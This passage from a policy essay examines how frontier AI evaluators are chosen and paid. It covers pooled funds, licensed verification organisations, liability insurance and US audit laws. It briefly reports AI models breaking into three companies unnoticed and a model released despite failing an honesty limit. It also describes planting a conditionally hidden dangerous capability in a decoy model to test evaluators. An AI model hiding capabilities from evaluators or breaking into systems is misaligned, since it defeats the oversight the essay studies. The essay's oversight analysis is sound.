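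For example, someone could train a model to show a dangerous ability only under certain conditions, then send it to evaluators as an ordinary new release. If they missed the ability, their test was too weak, even if they had followed their plan closely. This would be hard to arrange, because an AI company would have to cooperate and someone would have to guard a deliberately dangerous model. The evaluators might also recognise the decoy. A harmless hidden skill, such as fluency in an invented programming language, would be safer but would be weaker evidence of how well the evaluators could find a real hazard.

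Somebody must also run these checks without becoming dependent on the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could hire and adapt faster than a government department, but it would recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

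### Letting someone else choose

A regulator can choose the evaluator and still have the company pay. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. This brings r in the formula close to zero, because a company cannot punish a frank evaluator by hiring a different one next time.

An assigned evaluator may still hope for other work from the company, so assignment works best together with a ban on other business between them. Assignment also requires a company to show its secrets to an organisation it did not choose and may not trust. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have the licensing body check evaluators' physical and computer security first.

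Their main proposal goes further and changes who pays as well. It is a compulsory pooled fund, which would work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee is on a sliding scale and reflects the expected work, including how complex the assessment is and how much the models change.
2. A fund administrator collects and holds the money. It belongs to the licensing body but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators take part. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, and independent auditors check its accounts every year.
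3. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting their test plans. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects any bid that falls short on method, security, expertise or staffing, and compares prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
4. The company can object that the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
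5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. The evaluator gets no more for a favourable result, and no more for finding extra failures.

The administrator divides the fund into five accounts. One pays for ordinary evaluations. Another is a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting models. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto the reserve's use. The other three pay for shared methods and training, public reports, and administration.

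This arrangement would do more for test design than recusal or a ban on consulting. People with no stake in the result would compare rival plans for the same job before any testing began, and the shared-methods account could pay for tests that no single company would want to fund. But evaluators would have a reason to please the committee, so they would learn to propose virus tests, for example, if its members all worried about engineered viruses.

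Bidding could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release models about every two months, and a round of bids could easily take that long. The committee could avoid the delay by assigning an evaluator to a whole family of models in advance, although a longer assignment would give the evaluator and the company more time to become friendly. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the bodies their plan relies on do not exist yet.

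An earlier plan, by Koivula and Tlaie in Tech Policy Press, would be simpler to start. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million as of July 2025. A $50 million contribution would be more than three times CAISI's current yearly budget. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding.

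That plan begins with voluntary payments, so a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years. Trustees have to agree before anyone can end a member's contract, so Meta can't dismiss a critic on its own, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. American drug companies, by contrast, have had to pay fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

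### Licensed evaluators

Other proposals let the company choose its evaluator, but only from those with a licence. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed this idea as "regulatory markets". The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators. AI developers must pay for oversight from these regulators, which compete for their business. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers. American lawmakers call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

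Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon become outdated, while private evaluators can keep improving their methods. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that steady demand for evaluations would attract engineers and auditors, so more of the expertise would be outside the AI companies. They also point out that Anthropic's models broke into three companies months before Anthropic noticed, and that no independent institution existed that would have found out. Freedman has an interest in the idea because he runs Fathom, but he is right that such an institution was missing.

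The Institute for Law & AI objects in an AI Frontiers essay that developers would typically choose and pay their own independent verification organisation (IVO), which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same problem, and licensing an IVO does not remove it.

The problem is worse if each IVO also designs its own test, because a company that chooses its IVO then also chooses its test. Suppose that five licensed IVOs use tests that detect 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of hazardous models. A company that wants to launch without trouble will pick the IVO with the 40% test. If a regulator assigned the IVOs at random, the same tests would detect 60% of hazardous models on average.

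A licence gives an evaluator more to lose. If losing it would cost the hypothetical evaluator another $100 million, exposure would cost $150 million in total, and frankness would be more profitable once the chance of exposure passed 4%. But the regulator has to be willing to revoke the licence, and revoking it would be hard if only three organisations in the country could do the work.

### Compulsory insurance

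The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance instead. If a model caused a disaster, a lenient IVO that had passed it might lose clients, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out how dangerous the model is before setting a price, and could hire its own evaluators or insist on a better test. The institute's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests tying premiums to safety standards and certification, and compares this to the discounts car insurers give to encourage safe driving.

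An insurer may also benefit from precautions that its customers have little reason to take. In an example from a blog post by the Institute for Law and AI, a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to consider them, but a company that insures the whole street does.

In the earlier example of a lax and a rigorous test, the hazard would cause $10 billion in harm, and the rigorous test had a 1.2% chance of preventing it. If the law required the developer to carry $2 billion of insurance, and the courts would hold it liable for at least that much, the rigorous test would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $24 million. It would cost the developer $9.8 million, including $5 million for the test and $4.8 million in expected delay. A premium discount between $9.8 million and $24 million would leave both the developer and the insurer better off, so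 the developer would probably choose the rigorous test.

This result depends on how often courts make developers pay. If a developer had to pay only one time in four, because victims often couldn't trace the harm to its model, the test would save the insurer just $6 million, and no discount would suit both sides. The insurer also has no reason to care about the $8 billion of harm above the policy's limit.

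Rare, very large losses are hard to price. An insurer that put the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim at one in 1,000, when it was really one in 200, would expect to pay an average of $2 million a year instead of $10 million. It would learn almost nothing from ten years without a claim, because the chance of such a run is 99% at the lower risk and 95% at the higher one. Insurers also compete on price, so the one that most underestimates the danger may win the most customers. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks, unlike car accidents, can be systemic and global, so many claims could arrive at once.

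Insurers seem wary of covering AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' precautions.

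Freedman and Hadfield expect insurers to enter the market once independent evaluators can tell them about the risks. If they are right, compulsory insurance would need good evaluations before it could work, so it could not replace them. It would mainly help by letting insurers, who lose money when a test misses a hazard, choose the evaluator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a smaller step, which is for governments that buy AI to require the leading developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Two of its authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a requirement.

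### Assurance levels

Insurers and other readers also need to know how thorough an evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their findings mostly cover a single system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company, including its computing hardware, its security and how it makes decisions.

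Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more access to private information and a view of risks across the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

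These labels would make it harder for a company to present a brief check as a full audit. But the company would still choose and pay its auditor, so it could buy a level 2 audit from the most lenient firm. The paper therefore calls for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping around, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also recommends letting auditors define their own measures and criteria. Otherwise, an auditor with excellent access could still do no more than confirm the results of a test that the company had designed.

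### What the laws require

American lawmakers have adopted few of these remedies. The table compares four state laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as introduced in July 2026.

| Law | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses and pays? | How does it define independence? | Who writes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay doesn't depend on the result | The developer sets its own thresholds, and the auditor checks compliance |
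| California SB 813 | No | Not specified; the company assessed may pay market rates | No operational or management dependence on the company, and freedom from its control | The IVO proposes its methods to a state agency |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors of compliance with state law have to register from 2029 | Not specified; the company audited may pay a reasonable fee | No relationship likely to impair judgement, and no auditing of one's own work | The auditor, using recognised industry standards where they exist |
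| Connecticut's pilot | No | Typically the developer | The state approves up to five IVOs | The state sets risk standards, and IVOs assess systems against them |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, an IVO assessment every six months for the largest developers, and a yearly compliance audit for a wider group | Typically the developer | IVOs are independent of the AI industry; compliance auditors have no financial interest | The IVO proposes its methods, and the Commerce Department approves them |

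California, Illinois and New York have frontier AI laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law. But the developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The audit can therefore show that a company followed its own rules, but weaker rules are easier to follow.

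An audit of this kind would still have some value. When xAI released a coding model that had failed the company's own honesty limit, a compliance auditor would have had to consider whether the exception was valid, though not whether the limit was sensible.

The laws also differ in which relationships they forbid. Illinois bans a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term, so a court might apply it to Accenture and Anthropic's joint business group, or only to shares and similar investments. AB 1405 is broader and covers any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

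AB 1405 also bans people from auditing their own work, including assessments they designed for the company. The rule would probably bar SecureBio from auditing Anthropic's use of the virology tasks that SecureBio helped build. But the law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover an ordinary test of whether a model can help make a virus.

AB 1405's rule on auditors' future jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

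California's SB 813 changed even more. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a new state commission on AI standards and safety, and audits based on an "advanced safety standard". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither. It gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as IVOs, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

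Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, describes the framework as voluntary. Companies have a modest reason to use it, because a court can consider an audit that followed an approved standard when someone sues over harm from an AI system. In Connecticut, certification can also help a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. If courts give much weight to these audits, companies will have more reason to get audited and to look for a lenient audit.

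The FRONTIER Act would do the most to reduce conflicts of interest in test design. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill has two separate checks. An IVO assesses whether a company's safety framework is good enough, and another auditor checks whether the company follows it. Illinois has only the second check. The first check applies to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

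The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an organisation seeking an IVO licence to submit a plan that includes its benchmarks and methods. An official in the Commerce Department could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could ask expert panels for advice. This would let a public body veto test designs without writing the tests itself. The official would have only 180 days after the bill became law to issue the licensing rules, and the title of an online post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, suggests the department might not be ready.

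The standard is also open to interpretation. A framework is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two IVOs that agree on every test score could still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, because one expects the model to cure more diseases. A company could then choose the more optimistic IVO.

Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This rule is useful because it gives IVOs a reason to report problems frankly. It could also encourage them to fill their reports with warnings to protect themselves, and readers would then struggle to tell which ones were serious.

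LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July text, which gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and would have overridden state safeguards. BillTrack50 notes that the overridden laws would have included new state auditing rules. The sponsors have since revised the bill, and in December Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that none of the main proposals before Congress would override stronger state laws.

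Most of these laws therefore regulate the evaluator and leave much of the test design to the evaluator or the developer. Fathom considers this a strength of the FRONTIER Act, since a testing method written into a statute could soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep methods out of the law, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose who supplies them. Illinois, for example, could keep its yearly audit but have a state agency assign the auditor from an approved list, and have the auditor judge both the developer's thresholds and its compliance with them.
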